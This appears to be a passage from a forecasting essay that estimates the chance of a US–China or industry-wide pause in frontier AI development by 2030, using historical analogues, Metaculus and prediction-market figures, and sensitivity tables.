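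Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries don't need trust as long as each is confident that the other is constrained. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded the consultancy Gladstone AI and have interviewed arms control negotiators. They think a treaty won't happen because the US Senate would have to ratify it. In an October 2026 interview (Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*), they said they expect a deadly AI incident instead. Jeremie Harris imagined a month-long power cut that kills two million people, after which Trump would deal directly with Xi. He added that the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not exist yet.

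Forecasters have been less confident that a disaster would be enough. In August 2025, *Forecasting AI Futures*, a set of questions on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, showed a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. The remaining 22% covers any sufficient response, which might not include a pause.

The closest historical comparison is a worldwide halt of a profitable product, which has a rate of 3% to 6% per trigger. Military rivalry and weak verification suggest a lower figure for AI, so the central estimate here is 2%, with a range of 0.5% to 8%. This estimate implies that China would join about a quarter of the pauses that bind most American developers. That share would be much higher if a president would stop American companies only as part of a deal with Beijing. Pauses confined to the United States would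 then be rarer, and the 8% upper end would be too high.

### Six months or several years

Past halts on research and weapons tests all lasted more than six months, and about half lasted more than three years. Whether an AI pause would last as long probably depends on who takes part.

If only American companies stop, Chinese companies would catch up within a year or so, and the pressure to resume would be intense. Even a one-in-ten chance that such a pause lasts three years seems generous. If both countries stop, neither falls behind the other, so the historical share of one half is a better guide. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) uses a similar scale. It puts the time secured for safety work at one to three years under a plan that relies on the US government, and about ten years under one that relies on strong international cooperation.

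Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of the MIRI proposal) argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a temporary halt would be extended by default, because no known method can prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. His example was Germany's nuclear moratorium, which was meant to last three months. But German electricity companies were not competing with a foreign industry that could overtake them in that time.

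The middle value of 8% per trigger combines a 2% chance of a pause that includes China and a 6% chance of an American-only pause. Assuming that half of the pauses that include China and a tenth of the American-only ones last three years, the chance of a three-year pause is 1.6% per trigger. The table repeats this calculation for the low and high values, with two triggers expected by the end of 2030.

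| Kind of pause | Chance per trigger (low, middle, high) | Probability by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Most leading developers, at least six months | 2%, 8%, 20% | 4%, 15%, 33% |
| Most leading developers, at least three years | 0.4%, 1.6%, 5.2% | 1%, 3%, 10% |
| United States and China, at least six months | 0.5%, 2%, 8% | 1%, 4%, 15% |
| United States and China, at least three years | 0.25%, 1%, 4% | 0.5%, 2%, 8% |

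The first row is the pause defined at the outset. Its probability is about 15%, and anything from 5% to 35% would be defensible.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the 15% estimate and changes one thing at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per trigger | 2% to 20% | 4% to 33% |
| Triggers a year | 0.25 to 1 | 8% to 27% |
| Deadline | End of 2028 to end of 2032 | 8% to 21% |
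| Minimum length | Three years or six months | 3% or 15% |
| China must take part | Yes or no | 4% or 15% |

Doubling the trigger rate, the chance per trigger or the number of years has the same effect in the formula. The chance per trigger adds the most uncertainty to the answer because its plausible values differ tenfold, while those for the trigger rate differ about fourfold. A single clear case of how governments respond to a serious AI disaster would therefore narrow the range more than further historical research on how often triggers occur.

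Using the lowest values of both inputs, or the highest values of both, widens the range to 2–55%. But both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together, because counting a trigger every year means including weaker ones.

The last two rows of the table reflect choices about how to define a pause. Requiring China to take part lowers the probability almost as much as requiring the pause to last three years. Two people who give "a pause" a 3% and a 15% chance may therefore disagree only about what counts as a pause.

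### Forecasts of long pauses

In his 2023 essay, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He wrote that this could happen through an explicit law, a temporary pause that governments keep extending, or rules so strict that they amount to a ban. No government has taken any of these routes since.

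Barnett's range looks far higher than the 3% above, but he set no deadline. With the middle inputs, the chance of a pause of at least three years is about 0.8% a year, which adds up to 10% after 13 years and 50% after 87. With the high inputs, it reaches 10% in 4 years and 50% in 27. The bottom of his range therefore fits the middle estimate over a decade or two, while the top requires assuming that governments are much more willing to act. Barnett also thought that keeping up a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, since training keeps getting cheaper. Given that view, his upper figure of 50% is surprisingly high, although a delay of just over ten years would count.

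One commenter who disputed Barnett's estimates that year put the chance of a worldwide pause at practically zero. He listed ten countries and regions that could compete in AI, gave each a 20% chance of pausing, and multiplied these to get 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Another replied that the chances aren't independent, because every government would be reacting to the same evidence about the danger. If the first country has a 20% chance of pausing and each of the other nine has an 80% chance of following those before it, the chance that all ten pause is 2.7%. The first commenter's better argument was that the reward for defecting grows as more countries pause, so the last one to join has the most to gain by staying out. Since then, the leading developers have remained concentrated in the United States and China, and a useful pause would not need all ten from the start.

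Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated a 30% chance that human regulation would prevent AI able to do nearly all work at human cost from arriving by 2043. They gave a separate 10% chance to a delay caused by AI itself, for instance by warning people to slow down. Both figures assume that the technical obstacles have already been overcome, which they thought would make people afraid for their jobs and governments eager to act. A 30% chance spread evenly over twenty years is about 7% in any four-year period. But the chance may not be spread evenly, because they expected the pressure to regulate to grow as AI improved. Regulation can also delay a technology without halting it, so the 30% may include outcomes other than a pause. Since 2023, the technology has advanced quickly and the US government has moved away from restrictions.

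### Forecasts of a treaty

Metaculus has posted several versions of a question about a treaty between the United States and China that controls or monitors AI development. Some require the countries to be "party to" the treaty, and others require them to have "signed" it.

| Date of reading | Wording | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Party to | 20% | 30% | 37% |
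| January 2025 | Signed | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| July 2025 | Party to | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| August 2025 | Party to | 16% | 25% | |

The "party to" figures come from Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), from an earlier reading of the same question, and from the August 2025 collection already mentioned. The much higher figures come from Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which only 19 people had answered. Signing is easier than ratifying, but the difference is too big for that to explain all of it. With so few forecasters, a few optimists could account for the rest.

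A treaty that only monitored AI would count, so the figure for a treaty that stops training should be lower. That fits the 4% estimate for a joint pause by the end of 2030. The two governments have since set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither is a treaty.

In an earlier exercise, held in 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought together about twenty forecasters and experts, some of whom wrote a story set before 2030 about how a treaty might come about. Terrorists use a model at the level of GPT-5 to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal persuades the United States to lead a treaty that bans training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. China resists, then joins because its access to chips depends on joining. In the story, China is at least five years behind and has never matched GPT-4. In reality, Chinese developers are months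 behind, so an offer of chips would now secure much less cooperation.

### Forecasts of company pauses

Forecasts about single companies are a poor substitute for a forecast of a coordinated pause, but they can already be checked against what happened.

In June 2025, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance that any of the three labs would announce a pause of any length in all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) gave a 10% chance that at least three labs would jointly promise to constrain their models' abilities by the same date. By November 2025, the forecasts had fallen to 0.1% and 0.5%. OpenAI announced its first training pause of 2026 in August, less than eight months after the deadline.

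The betting exchange Kalshi offered a looser question, on whether xAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI would pause any AI research or training for safety reasons before 2027. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027* showed an implied chance of 10% in early June 2026, with only about $5,000 traded. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed 13% that month. OpenAI's August pause appears to meet the market's published terms.

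By October 10, traders on another exchange, Polymarket, gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training before the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The delay that Anthropic later disclosed began in November.

These questions set a lower bar than a coordinated pause, since one company could satisfy most of them in a week. But their prices rose from almost nothing to 40% in under a year, after a single summer of incidents. The formula assumes a steady rate of triggers, so it can't represent a change that sudden. If serious AI incidents are now becoming more common, the assumed half a trigger a year is too low. One trigger a year would raise the estimate for a six-month pause from 15% to 27%.
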